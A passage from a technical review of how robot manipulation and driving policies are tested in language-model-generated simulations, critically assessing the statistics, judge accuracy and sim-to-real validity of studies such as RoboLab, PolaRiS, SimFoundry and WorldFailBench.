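| Coke can to table | 6 | 4 |
| Cup to sink | 4 | 3 |
| Water bottle to coffee table | 3 | 2 |
| All 100 scenes | 16 | 12 |

Pfaff and colleagues conclude that the system can detect "meaningful differences in policy quality". The numbers are too small to support this. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

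$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.84}{100} + \frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{100}} \approx 0.049,$$

or 4.9 percentage points, which is larger than the 4-point gap.

Both policies attempted the same scenes, so a paired comparison, which uses only the scenes where one policy succeeded and the other failed, would be more sensitive. The paper's appendix gives only totals for each task, so the number of such scenes is unknown. Given those totals, the evidence would be strongest if the standard policy succeeded in every scene where the degraded one did, plus four more. If the policies were equally good, all four extra scenes would favour the same policy with probability $2 \times 0.5^4 = 0.125$, so these results can't reach the usual 5% threshold.

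Without pairing, a tester would need about 1,200 scenes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 16% and 12%. At about $14 per SceneSmith room, the scenes alone would cost more than $16,000.

The 84 failures of the standard policy are also hard to interpret. Some scenes may have had no grasp that cleared the surrounding clutter, and in others the planner may have run out of time. At least one of the two policies succeeded in between 16 and 28 of the 100 scenes, so those are known to be possible, but the rest may or may not be.

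### How good was the judge?

The agent that judges each rollout can measure distances between objects, check which ones are touching, and render the scene from several angles. For the fruit task, it checks each pair of fruit and plate that could satisfy the instruction. It uses the rendered images when the geometry is inconclusive, such as when it is unclear whether an object is inside a container.

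Pfaff and colleagues checked 300 of the agent's judgments by hand, covering the starting state of each scene and the final state under each policy. The agent's judgment matched the human label in 299 cases (99.7%). In the remaining case, a fruit had landed on the edge of a plate, which the person labeled a success and the agent labeled a failure.

The agent counted 28 successes among the 300 states, and counting the disputed fruit as a success brings the total to 29. The scene prompts were written to leave the task undone, so all the starting states should be failures. A judge that always answered "fail" would have agreed with people in 271 cases, or about 90%.

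The agent recognised 28 of the 29 successes, though with so small a sample its true miss rate could be as high as 18%. Mistaking a failure for a success is a worse error in a failure search, because it hides a failure. The agent never did this in the 171 final states that people labelled as failures, which puts its false-success rate below about 2% for tasks like these.

The agent's balanced accuracy works out to about 98%, versus 77% for FailBench's best model. The tasks differ, but it probably helped that the agent could look up in the simulator's record whether the fruit was touching the plate, while FailBench's models had to judge from images.

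### Weaknesses shared by several policies

In *Genie Sim 3.0*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested trained policies on a larger scale. Genie Sim is a simulation platform built around robots from the company AgiBot, and language models generate both its scenes and its tests.

A user describes a scene in conversation, and a language model turns the description into a list of objects and relations such as "on" or "adjacent". A search program finds the closest matches among 5,140 prepared assets, and the model then writes a short program that places them. This program randomizes the positions, layout and choice of objects, so each run gives a different scene. It also produces a graph of the objects and their relations.

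A language model uses a finished scene to write instructions and a matching evaluation file for the simulator. A vision-language model can then compare images from the rollout with the task and explain its assessment. Yin and colleagues say the benchmark has more than 100,000 test scenarios.

Researchers fine-tuned four vision-language-action models on simulated demonstrations and measured how changing one part of the test affected the models' scores, which range from 0 to 1.

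| Change to the test | π0.5 | ACoT-VLA | GR00T N1.7 | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 0.750 | 0.760 | 0.650 | 0.370 |
| Reworded instruction | −0.061 | −0.021 | +0.028 | −0.038 |
| Background and lighting | −0.041 | −0.023 | −0.004 | +0.011 |
| Image quality | −0.151 | −0.171 | −0.161 | −0.063 |
| Camera position | −0.175 | −0.256 | −0.201 | −0.067 |
| Robot's starting pose | −0.258 | −0.217 | −0.221 | −0.130 |

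The three stronger policies handled new wording and new lighting well but lost between 23% and 34% of their score when the camera or the robot started in a different position. π0's score fell least, but Yin and colleagues point out that this was only because it was low to begin with.

Training may explain part of this pattern, because Genie Sim's training data varies the lighting and the wording. But the data also varies the robot's starting pose, and changing that pose still reduced the performance of three of the four policies the most.

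Yin and colleagues describe the baseline as a single pick-and-place task, but its four scores are identical to the policies' averages on a separate set of ten instruction-following tasks. If the baseline is that average, the size of each drop could partly reflect a difference between tasks. The ranking of the changes would be less affected.

In other tests, some policies located objects well but arranged them poorly. π0.5 and ACoT-VLA scored about 0.8 at picking up an object described by its position. No policy scored above 0.30 at sorting cubes by size, putting numbers in order, stacking bowls or stacking three blocks. On clearing a desktop, three policies scored zero and the fourth scored 0.02.

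When every policy fails, the test may be flawed. These policies learned from demonstrations made for the same tasks in the same simulator, so a person or a planner must have completed at least some versions of the tasks. Some test scenes may still have been impossible, and some verdicts may have been wrong. The scores may also be higher because the training and test scenes came from the same source.

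People chose the five kinds of change in the table before testing began. The results help an engineer decide which of those changes to worry about, but they can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody had thought of.

### Starting from the behaviour

*ReGen* uses a language model to think of the situations, working backwards from something the robot does. For a car that stops abruptly, the process runs as follows:

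1. A language model or the user proposes causes, such as an emergency vehicle approaching from behind or a fallen tree.
2. The model then rejects implausible causes, such as a jaywalker in another city.
3. For each remaining cause, it selects the objects needed from the simulator's list. The driving simulator has no tree that can fall, so ReGen drops that cause.
4. It fills in the details. For the emergency vehicle, it picks an ambulance with its siren on, behind the car in the next lane.
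5. It writes out the order of events: the ambulance approaches, the car brakes and stops, and the ambulance passes. A constraint solver finds starting positions and speeds that produce this order.

The model identified plausible causes with 98% accuracy, but chose suitable end positions for vehicles with 81% accuracy in a small test.

ReGen used SafeBench, a benchmark for driving policies, to test whether such scenes cause failures. It kept the hostile behaviours from ChatScene, another language-model system, and changed the surroundings. It then compared the resulting collision rates with those of ChatScene and four methods that use no language model.

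| Situation | ReGen | ChatScene | Best method without a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle while driving straight | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Obstacle while turning | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Changing lanes | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Passing a vehicle | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The systems with language models caused far more collisions in the two obstacle situations, but fewer when one vehicle passed another. Most differences between ReGen and ChatScene were tiny. ReGen's harder scenes included groups of pedestrians, which force the car to swerve further than a single person would.

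No reference driver attempted these scenes, so some of the collisions may have been unavoidable. The developers checked for cars and pedestrians that started too close to avoid, but that check could miss a crowd that later blocks every way out.

ReGen also tested three vision-language models from 2024 on its scenarios. Each model received three images from a scenario, along with the positions and speeds of everything in it, and had to choose the car's next action. The models were right in 50% to 63% of these scenarios, compared with 77% to 90% in two existing driving datasets. They often chose to brake behind debris when the expected answer was to change lanes.

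This looks like a real weakness, but ReGen works backwards from a behaviour to a scene and treats that behaviour as the expected answer, even though other responses may also be correct. A scene that could have caused a lane change could also justify braking, and a cautious driver might well prefer to stop. Each scene therefore still needs its own success check.

ReGen's developers generated scenes for robot arms and measured how varied the scenes were, but did not search them for policy failures. They took ten reward functions from RoboGen and generated five settings for each, such as opening a door to let a pet in or to collect a delivery. Of the 50 environments, 38 worked. Most of the others needed an object to move in a way its model didn't allow, such as a shelf that was supposed to open.

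ReGen's approach would suit a search for failures, because the required movement stays the same while the surroundings change. If a policy opens the door for a delivery but not when a dog is waiting outside, the dog is the likely cause. In the current scenes, though, the dog would stay still, because objects in ReGen's manipulation simulator can't move by themselves.

### How many failed tests were possible?

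*VLAMotor* selects its tests from a pool of random ones made by *VLATest* (2024), a tool with ten operations for varying a scene. No language model proposes the tests. The original *VLATest* study generated 18,604 scenes and ran seven vision-language-action models on four kinds of task, which took more than 580 hours of GPU time.

The selection relies on the policy's training data. For each candidate test, VLAMotor reads the policy's internal representation just before it outputs an action, and finds the training examples with the most similar representations. For policies with continuous actions, it then compares the policy's action $\hat{a}$ with the expert's action $a_j$ in each of those examples. Leaving out a small constant, the score is

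$$U = -\log \frac{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-\lVert \hat{a} - a_j \rVert^2 / \gamma}}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = e^{-d_j/\tau},$$

where $d_j$ is the distance to example $j$, and $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are settings. A high score means that the policy is about to do something unlike what experts did in similar situations.

VLAMotor's score mainly measures how much the policy's behaviour differs from its nearest training examples, although the paper describes it as favouring tests far from the training data. In the formula, adding the same amount to every distance multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels out. A scene unlike anything in training can therefore get a low score if the policy copies its nearest examples. A further step removes tests that are too similar to one another.

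The developers ran 100 selected tests for each combination of three policies and four tasks, and the policies failed 1,108 of the 1,200. On the two policies that both tools support, the failure rate was 90.4% for selected tests (723 of 800) and 83.6% for random ones (669 of 800). The difference is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the policies already failed most random tests, which left little room for improvement. Selection may have helped more with variety, as a measure of how much of the robot's range of movements the tests covered rose from 64% to 83%.

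With failure rates this high, it matters how many of the tests were possible to pass. VLAMotor includes a tool that could have measured this. After a failure, an agent running on GPT-5-mini diagnoses the problem and plans a repair from a library of 16 skills, such as locating the object again or retrying the grasp with a different gripper width. A motion planner carries out the plan, and the original success check is run again. Each successful repair produces a demonstration for training and, if the check is right, proves that the test was possible. But VLAMotor doesn't report how many of the 1,108 failures the agent repaired.

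After retraining on those demonstrations, the policies passed 683 of 1,200 new tests. This gives a rough estimate of how many of the original failures were on possible tests. If the new tests were like the old ones and the success checks were correct, at most 517 of every 1,200 tests were impossible. At least $1{,}108 - 517 = 591$ of the original failures, or 53%, were therefore on possible tests. The true share is probably higher, because the developers inspected the remaining failures and attributed most of them to jittery or erratic robot movement.

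VLAMotor's results don't show that its tests are good at finding particular weaknesses. The developers rebuilt 80 new tests with a real robot, and the original π0.5 failed all of them. They present this as confirmation that the tests work in reality, but it could equally mean that π0.5 was a poor match for this robot and its cameras. After retraining in simulation, π0.5 passed 46 of the 80, so many of the tasks were possible. But when a policy fails every test, the results don't show which features of a scene cause trouble. Finding those features requires comparing failed tests with passed ones, yet the developers call the 92 tests that the original policies passed in simulation "ineffective".

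In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested policies that usually succeeded, changing only the shape of the object. Their program moves a few points on the object's surface, and the rest of the surface follows smoothly. It tries many such deformations in simulation, keeps the ones that most harm the policy's performance and varies them again.

Goel and colleagues tested a policy that inserted a normal plug 96% of the time in simulation. On two slightly deformed plugs, its success rate fell to 25% and 45%. They then trained a separate copy on each deformed plug, and these copies succeeded 88% and 94% of the time, so the plugs could be inserted and the original policy's failures were genuine. They also 3D-printed both plugs and tried each 40 times with a real arm. The original policy succeeded in 22.5% and 55% of attempts, and the retrained copies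 in 90% and 82.5%.

Retraining a policy that failed a test can show that the test is possible, but it takes a lot of compute. Unlike the success of a planner that uses hidden information, the retrained policy's success also shows that the original policy had enough information to do the task, because both policies have the same inputs and controls.

### Do language models choose better tests than chance?

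Goel and colleagues also ran one of the few controlled comparisons between a model's choices and random ones. In their system, GPT-4o suggests which points to move on an object, based on pictures of it. They compared its suggestions with the same number of points chosen at random from the same list of candidates, using 22 household objects and a policy that predicts grasps. The table shows the average fall in the policy's success rate, relative to its rate on the normal object.

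| Points chosen | Random deformations | Optimised deformations |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.3% | 68.4% |
| By GPT-4o | 65.1% | 76.3% |

GPT-4o's choice of points made little difference when the deformations were random, but it added about 8 percentage points when an optimiser searched for the worst deformations. Choosing good points seems to help mainly when another method works out how far and in which direction to move them.

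In some cases, such as opening a drawer, points chosen by hand reduced success more than the model's did (98.9% against 61.9%). With household objects, the model's points reduced success more (76.3% against 63.4%). The model sometimes chose badly on specialised parts such as USB connectors, so the system lets the user choose the points instead.

This comparison covers shapes, not tasks or scenes. The nearest equivalent for scenes is *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which a language-model agent called Bob writes robot policies as programs. A second agent, Alice, reads each program and its rollout records, then proposes scene changes that might make the program fail. For example, if the program locates an object only at the start, Alice can move the object halfway through the rollout. If the program always retries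 a failed grasp from the same direction, Alice can block that direction.

Alice tries several proposals on the current program and picks one that makes it fail. Bob then revises the program. Each proposal gets the score

$$U = (1 - s_0)\,\max(0,\; s_{\text{end}} - s_0),$$

where $s_0$ is the program's success rate in the changed scene before the revision, and $s_{\text{end}}$ is its rate two rounds later. Alice sees these scores when choosing later proposals. An impossible scene scores zero because the program never improves on it, so the later program serves as a kind of reference solver. But a possible scene that Bob can't fix also scores zero, and after two such results Alice can no longer propose that type of change. In a failure search, that rule would lose some of the hardest cases.

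Yoo and colleagues compared Alice with other sources of practice scenes on 12 tasks. Every version started from the same programs. The table shows average success on three benchmarks with altered scenes that neither agent had seen.

| Source of practice scenes | Success after revision |
|---|---|
| No extra scenes | 67.1% |
| Random changes | 66.8% |
| SFL, which keeps random scenes the program completes about half the time | 65.8% |
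| Eurekaverse, a language model that sees only success rates | 66.7% |
| Alice, seeing rollouts but not code | 69.6% |
| Alice, seeing rollouts and code | 81.8% |

Nearly all of Alice's advantage came from reading the program. A language model given only the program's success rate did no better than chance. Testing proposals before choosing one can't explain the advantage, because SFL also screens its scenes by the program's results and gained nothing.

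Most of the policies discussed so far are neural networks, which can't be read in this way. The most relevant result for them comes from the version of Alice that saw only rollouts, which beat random changes by less than 3 percentage points, a small margin for 12 tasks. The experiment also measured how much the programs improved, not how many failures each method found, so a method could find many genuine failures and still score badly if Bob couldn't learn from them.

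No published study appears to have given a language model, a random generator and a human designer the same number of tests on the same robot policy and counted the distinct genuine failures each found. The result of such a comparison could depend on whether it equalizes the number of tests or the spending. A random generator can rearrange existing objects for almost nothing, while a SceneSmith room costs about $14, so with equal spending the language model would have to find far more failures per scene to find more in total.

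## Do results in generated environments predict what real robots do?

A failure found in simulation can pass every check in the simulator and still never happen to a real robot. Simulated results can match reality in two ways. They can rank policies in the same order as tests on real robots, which is enough for choosing between two policies. They can also show a policy failing under the same conditions and for the same reasons as it does on a real robot, which is necessary for finding a policy's weaknesses.

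Most published comparisons measure only whether simulated and real-world tests produce the same ranking. Successful training doesn't show that results in a generated environment predict real performance either. GenSim's tasks helped a real robot learn, but a task can teach a useful movement without being an accurate test.

### The right ranking with the wrong failures

Suppose three policies each attempt the soup task 100 times on a real robot and 100 times in simulation. Half the attempts are at a cluttered counter and half are in dim light. These numbers are invented:

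| Policy | Real failures (clutter, dim light) | Real success | Simulated failures (clutter, dim light) | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18, 2 | 80% | 2, 18 | 80% |
| B | 36, 4 | 60% | 4, 36 | 60% |
| C | 45, 15 | 40% | 15, 45 | 40% |

The simulation predicts every success rate exactly, but the real robot fails mostly in clutter, while the simulated one fails mostly in dim light. An engineer who relied on the simulation would collect more training data in dim light and leave the robot's main problem, clutter, unaddressed.

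Researchers usually report agreement with two measures, and neither would reveal this error. The Pearson correlation, $r$, is 1 when the real and simulated success rates lie on a rising straight line. The rates don't have to be equal, so real rates of 80%, 60% and 40% would correlate perfectly with simulated rates of 20%, 15% and 10%. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how costly the ranking errors are. For $N$ policies with real success rates $R_i$ and simulated rates $S_i$,

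$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big].$$

The last factor is 1 when two policies rank in a different order in simulation than in reality, and 0 otherwise. If the simulation had swapped policies B and C, those two would each contribute their real difference of 0.2 and policy A would contribute 0, giving an MMRV of 0.13. In the table, $r$ is 1 and the MMRV is 0, the best possible values.

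### How RoboLab generates scenes and tasks

RoboLab is a useful case because it includes a generator, a hand-made benchmark and a comparison with real robots. Yang and colleagues generate a tabletop scene in four steps:

1. A language model receives a theme, such as "messy counter", and a catalogue of about 300 assets with their sizes. It writes a scene plan, for example an apple and an orange in a bowl, a banana on a plate, and a mug and a spoon within 12 centimetres of the bowl.
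2. A spatial solver turns the plan into positions. It places the bowl and plate before the fruit, pushes overlapping objects apart, and shifts everything at random if the number of overlaps stops falling.
3. The simulator runs the scene for 300 steps under gravity and flags any object that moves more than about 2 centimetres.
4. If the solver fails or an object is unstable, the model receives an error message with suggestions, such as putting more objects inside containers, and revises the plan.

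The solver sometimes changes the plan without reporting an error. If the plan puts an apple on a plate that isn't in the scene, the solver places the apple anywhere on the table.

Yang and colleagues compared 100 of these scenes with scenes from a simpler method that spaces objects on a grid. GPT-4.1 picked RoboLab's version 82% of the time, though it was given only pictures.

The language model then writes an instruction and matching code for the task, given the objects in the scene, some example tasks and a library of ready-made success conditions. The pipeline checks that the code is valid Python, that the objects it refers to are in the scene, and that anything meant to go inside a container will fit. It sends errors back to the model for repair. No solver attempts the task, so these checks don't prove that a robot can do it.

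### How the policies did on RoboLab's hand-made tasks

Yang and colleagues' main benchmark has 120 pick-and-place tasks, which people created by hand rather than with this generator. Five policies trained on the real-robot DROID demonstrations attempted each task ten times.

| Policy | Success | Average score | Success on complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 0.43 | 13.5% |
| π0-FAST | 15.5% | 0.27 | 2.9% |
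| GR00T N1.6 | 7.2% | 0.17 | 0% |
| π0 | 5.0% | 0.12 | 0% |
| PaliGemma | 3.4% | 0.10 | 0% |

The score gives partial credit for steps such as grasping the right object. π0.5 earned an average of 0.35 even on the complex tasks it failed, so it often completed some of the steps. It succeeded in 66% of attempts at tasks that involved counting, but in only 21% of attempts at tasks where the instruction depended on spatial relations.

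Vaguer instructions for the same tasks reduced π0.5's success rate from 28.0% to 15.3%. Most policies also did worse with more objects on the table or more steps in the task. In an apparent exception, π0.5 succeeded on about 20% of seven-step tasks but on none of the slightly shorter or longer ones. Yang and colleagues traced this to a single task, putting cubes and blocks in a bin, which repeats one easy movement seven times.

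They also changed one part of the scene at a time in two simple tasks with a banana and a bowl:

| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting (range over four kinds of change) | 90–100% | 70–100% | 0–70% |
| Background | 85% | 70% | 25% |
| Object positions, within 10 cm | 95% | 55% | 22.5% |
| Object positions, within 30 cm | 62.5% | 35% | 17.5% |
| External camera position | 85% | 45% | 50% |
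| Wrist camera position | 60% | 25% | 10% |

Yang and colleagues' description of the policies as robust to lighting, with success rates of 90% to 100%, fits π0.5 but not π0, whose success rates ranged from 0% to 70%.

The researchers' sensitivity analysis for the cameras estimates $p(\theta \mid \text{success})$, where $\theta$ is how far a camera has moved, and corrects for how often they tested each displacement. They draw 5,000 samples from this distribution. The more tightly the samples cluster near zero, the more the policy tends to need the camera in its normal place.

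For every policy they analysed, the samples clustered near zero camera movement, tightly for the wrist camera and less tightly for the external one. A similar analysis of object positions found that success was most likely about half a metre from the robot's base, probably because of the arm's reach. The camera result depends partly on how the researchers measured movement, which was by adding metres to radians. A shift of 10 centimetres therefore counted the same as a rotation of about 6 degrees, and the measure can't show which of the two reduced success.

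A tester could use these results, for instance by checking how firmly the wrist camera is mounted. But the results are predictions about when a policy fails, and Yang and colleagues did not test them on a real robot.

### What RoboLab's correlation supports

The real-world evidence comes from RoboArena, a benchmark in which several institutions test policies on real robots. Four of the five policies had RoboArena ratings, and Yang and colleagues found that these four ranked in the same order on both benchmarks, with a Pearson correlation of 0.68.

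Four policies can be ranked in 24 orders, so a random ranking would match RoboArena's about 4% of the time. The order of the bottom two, π0 and PaliGemma, is also uncertain. They differed by 1.6 percentage points, which would be about two standard errors if all the rollouts were independent, but rollouts of the same task aren't. Swapping the two would reduce the rank correlation from 1.0 to 0.8. The result is still decent evidence that RoboLab can separate a strong policy from a weak one. But RoboArena uses different scenes and tasks, so the comparison doesn't test whether a policy that fails a given RoboLab task would also fail it in reality.

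The correlation uses only the hand-made tasks, so it doesn't validate the automatically generated ones either. For the 812 generated tasks, Yang and colleagues report o1's ratings of whether the instruction matched the success check. Of these tasks, 76% were rated fully aligned, 23% partly aligned and about 1% misaligned. The fully aligned share was only 57% for tasks about colour and 60% for counting, compared with 91% for instructions joined by words such as "and" or "or". Yang and colleagues conclude that people still need to review generated scenes and tasks.

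Skipping that review could have a large effect. Suppose every task that o1 did not judge fully aligned was faulty, and π0.5 failed all of those tasks and 72% of the others, the same failure rate as on the hand-made set. Only about 70% of its failures would then be genuine. This estimate is pessimistic because some partly aligned tasks may still be scored correctly, but o1 may also have missed some faults.

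### Copying a real scene

Copying a real scene into the simulator allows a more direct test, because the same tasks can run in both. *POLARIS* (usually written PolaRiS), by Jain, Zhang and colleagues, describes a system that does this from a video lasting a few minutes. A program converts the video into a Gaussian splat, a large collection of small coloured discs that together look like the scene from any angle. It also extracts a mesh for the physics engine. An image-to-3D model generates the objects, and a person arranges them and defines what counts as success. The process takes about an hour, including up to 20 minutes of human work.

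Jain and colleagues tested five policies in six scenes, with 20 real rollouts for each policy in each scene, or 600 in total. Using scores for partial progress, they found an average correlation of 0.83 between simulation and reality. For four of the policies, the correlation with RoboArena was 0.98. On LIBERO, the benchmark with nearly identical training and test environments, almost all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although they ranged from poor to good on the real robot.

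PolaRiS has a drawback for finding failures because it changes each policy before testing it in simulation. Jain and colleagues train each policy for another 1,000 steps, with a tenth of the data coming from about 350 simulated demonstrations in other scenes. This helps the policy cope with small visual differences, and without it the correlation was too low to rank the policies. They then compare the adapted policy in simulation with the original on the real robot. That is reasonable for ranking, but a search for failures would test a policy with slightly different parameters from the one in use, and the extra training could remove a real weakness or introduce a new one.

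They also varied the physics, changing friction and mass by up to 20% and the robot's controller settings by up to 10%. Every policy's score fell, but the correlation stayed at 0.76 or higher. The ranking therefore held up despite physical errors that lowered every score, which is another reason not to treat a good ranking as proof that the simulated failures are realistic.

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the copying and leaves the policies unchanged. A vision-language model lists the objects in a frame of the video. The program then cuts out the objects one at a time, filling in what was behind each. An image-to-3D model turns each cut-out into a mesh, other models estimate its position, mass and friction, and a physics simulator separates any objects that overlap. Ranawaka and colleagues adjusted positions by hand for the comparison with real robots,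 so those results don't come from the fully automatic version.

The comparison covers seven tasks, with 25 real and 25 simulated rollouts for each policy. Five policies attempted four of the tasks without further training. The other three tasks were harder, so the researchers first fine-tuned three policies on real demonstrations. They also ran the same tests in PolaRiS. The two success columns show averages over the policies.

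| Task | Policies | Real success | SimFoundry success | SimFoundry $r$ | PolaRiS $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowl and cup on plate | 3 | 80% | 33% | 0.883 | 0.500 |
| Store marker in drawer | 3 | 47% | 8% | 0.915 | 0.822 |
| Throw cup in bin | 3 | 23% | 1% | 0.910 | undefined |
| Put fruit on plate | 5 | 25% | 30% | 0.960 | 0.480 |
| Put cup in bowl | 5 | 90% | 74% | 0.907 | −0.396 |
| Put marker in cup | 5 | 67% | 65% | 0.995 | 0.512 |
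| Clear table | 5 | 13% | 21% | 0.810 | −0.037 |

SimFoundry's average correlation is 0.911, compared with about 0.31 for PolaRiS on the six tasks where PolaRiS's correlation is defined. But Ranawaka and colleagues left out the extra training that PolaRiS depends on, because they wanted to test existing policies unchanged. Their result shows that SimFoundry doesn't need that training. It doesn't contradict the much higher correlation that Jain and colleagues found for PolaRiS with the training included.

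Each correlation based on three policies is weak evidence on its own. Even if the simulated scores were unrelated to the real ones, three policies would produce a correlation above 0.9 roughly one time in seven. In the bin task, the policies succeeded once in 75 simulated rollouts, so the correlation of 0.910 depends entirely on that one success. The correlations based on five policies are stronger evidence, and the consistency across tasks adds support, though the tasks share many policies.

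The policies' average success rate in simulation was also close to the real one on the four easier tasks (47% versus 49%), but far lower on the three harder tasks (14% versus 50%). Even if every real failure on the harder tasks had a simulated match, about two in five simulated failures would have no real counterpart. Searching for failures in simulation would therefore produce many false alarms on these tasks, despite correlations of around 0.9.

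Some of the extra failures in simulation came from opening a drawer. π0.5 completed the drawer task in 60% of real rollouts but only 20% of simulated ones. When the simulated rollouts began with the drawer already open, its success rate rose to 76%. This implies that it opened the simulated drawer in only about a quarter of attempts, while the real robot must have opened the drawer in at least 60%. The simulated drawer was probably too hard to open, whether because of its physics, appearance or handle.

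Simulation can also overestimate how well a policy will perform on a real robot, especially if the policy was trained in that simulation. Ranawaka and colleagues trained a two-armed robot entirely in simulation to throw away a cup. It succeeded in 97% of simulated rollouts and none of the real ones.

### Simulating with a video model

A physics simulator needs a shape, a mass and a friction value for every object, and errors in any of them can change the result. Contact calculations can also go wrong, as when a simulated can shot out of its basket. A learned video model, often called a world model, avoids these problems because it doesn't use a physics engine. It is a neural network that takes the current camera images and the robot's next movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy uses those images to choose the robot's next movements, and the cycle repeats.

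Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, fine-tuned Google DeepMind's Veo 2 video generator on robot data and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The model generates all four camera views of a two-armed robot together, and people judged whether each generated rollout had succeeded. In familiar scenes, the predicted success rates ranked eight versions of a policy accurately across five tasks, but they were lower than the real robot's success rates.

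The researchers also tested invented scenes. They used an image editor to alter a photo from the robot's overhead camera, and the video model generated the other three views. They then rebuilt the edited scenes as closely as they could with real objects. For their best policy, the model predicted that extra soft toys would hurt performance least, a coloured cloth in the background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up most. Results from real trials largely matched these predictions, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06 across the kinds of change.

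This comes closer to matching failures than a ranking of policies does, because it concerns the conditions in which one policy fails. But the conditions were broad, and the measure was still a success rate. The generated videos also suggested a cause for some failures. When the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a more familiar banana. Choromanski and colleagues don't report how often the real robot made the same mistake.

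The researchers then used the model to look for unsafe behaviour. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro selected scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, leaving out those where the danger was clear without running the policy. In one generated video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props and saw the same behaviour. They don't report what share of predicted hazards failed to recur, so the examples show that the method can find real failures but not how reliable it is.

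The rollouts lasted only eight seconds, and the model was poor at simulating contact involving small objects. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching another.

### Do video models reproduce failures?

*WorldFailBench*, an October 2026 benchmark, tests failure agreement directly. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran five policies on 20 tasks in the RoboTwin physics simulator, 50 times per task, then ran the same policies from the same starting scenes in seven video models. In these results, the physics simulator stands in for reality. The benchmark also includes LIBERO tasks and 400 rollouts on a real humanoid robot.

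Two experts labelled the type of each failure and the stage at which it happened. In a planning failure, the robot chose the wrong object or step. In an execution failure, it chose correctly but did the step badly. The researchers also reran the physics simulator and compared results between runs to measure how much they vary by chance.

| Measure | Physics simulator, rerun | Seven video models |
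|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.942 | −0.307 to 0.597 |
| Correlation of failure rates at each stage | 0.903 | −0.123 to 0.095 |
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 6.1 points | 15.9 to 33.5 points |

DW05 had the highest success-rate correlation, 0.597, but its correlation for failure stages was only 0.052. It could partly rank the policies but gave almost no information about differences in where they failed. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of reference rollouts and while placing it in 16%. In the DreamDojo video model, those figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer using DreamDojo would therefore work on how the policy places the block, when the main problem was how it grasps it.

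The last test identifies the point at which a small change in the scene makes a policy fail. Zhang and colleagues moved, turned or resized an object in small steps and selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They then remeasured both rates with new random seeds. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success from 100% to 0%. Of seven video models, four predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a decrease of only 20 points.

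Across all models and pairs, 95.2% of the predicted changes were too small. This somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the researchers chose only pairs where the physics simulator had a sharp change. A model with an equally sharp change a few degrees away would appear to have missed it. Still, the best models identified the worse of the two conditions in only 69% of pairs for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size.

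Zhang and colleagues did not test the Veo-based system, so these results don't show how it would have performed. Nor do they show that physics simulators reproduce real failures. The published correlations for RoboLab, PolaRiS and SimFoundry use success or progress scores, which could hide the same kind of mismatch.

### Scenes with no real counterpart

Most generated kitchens exist only in a simulator, so evidence that results in them predict real performance has to come from real robots working in other scenes. RoboLab's comparison with RoboArena supports using a large set of reviewed, invented scenes to choose between policies of clearly different quality. It gives little reason to believe that a failure in any single scene would also happen on a real robot, because no real robot attempted the same scene.

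Copying a real scene is a better starting point, because a tester can check the simulated robot, cameras and several objects against the real ones before inventing anything. SimFoundry can then vary the copy by replacing a mug with one of a different shape, moving the objects or proposing new tasks. Ranawaka and colleagues call these variations digital cousins. But each new object has new estimates of shape, mass and friction, which the original comparison did not test.

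Ranawaka and colleagues provide some evidence about tasks proposed by a model. They recreated a cluttered table in simulation, had a vision-language model propose 13 tasks for it, and tested three policies both in simulation and on a real robot. The original π0.5 policy succeeded 30% of the time in simulation and 28% in reality. Of two versions fine-tuned on simulated demonstrations of the tasks, one scored 51% in simulation and 45% in reality, and the other scored 61% and 46%. The policies ranked in the same order in both settings, but simulation overstated the larger improvement, which was 31 points in simulation and 18 in reality. These are averages over all 13 tasks, so they don't show whether each policy failed the same tasks in both settings. Two of the tasks may also be faulty, because the instruction is to put an object in a bowl but the goal requires it to be "on top of" the bowl.

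The strongest check is to build the invented scene in the real world. Choromanski and colleagues did this with toys and cloths, and Goel and colleagues 3D-printed the deformed plugs they had found by searching in simulation. The original policy's success rates with the printed plugs were within 10 percentage points of the simulated ones. This is close agreement about particular failures, but the test covered only two objects and one policy.

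Building every scene would defeat the purpose of generating them, so a tester would have to choose a sample. The sample should include simulated successes as well as failures, because rebuilding only the failures would measure false alarms but not missed failures. For the bottle in *WorldFailBench*, four of the video models predicted that the policy would do better at the angle where it always failed in the physics simulator, so a tester who rebuilt only predicted failures could have left that angle out.
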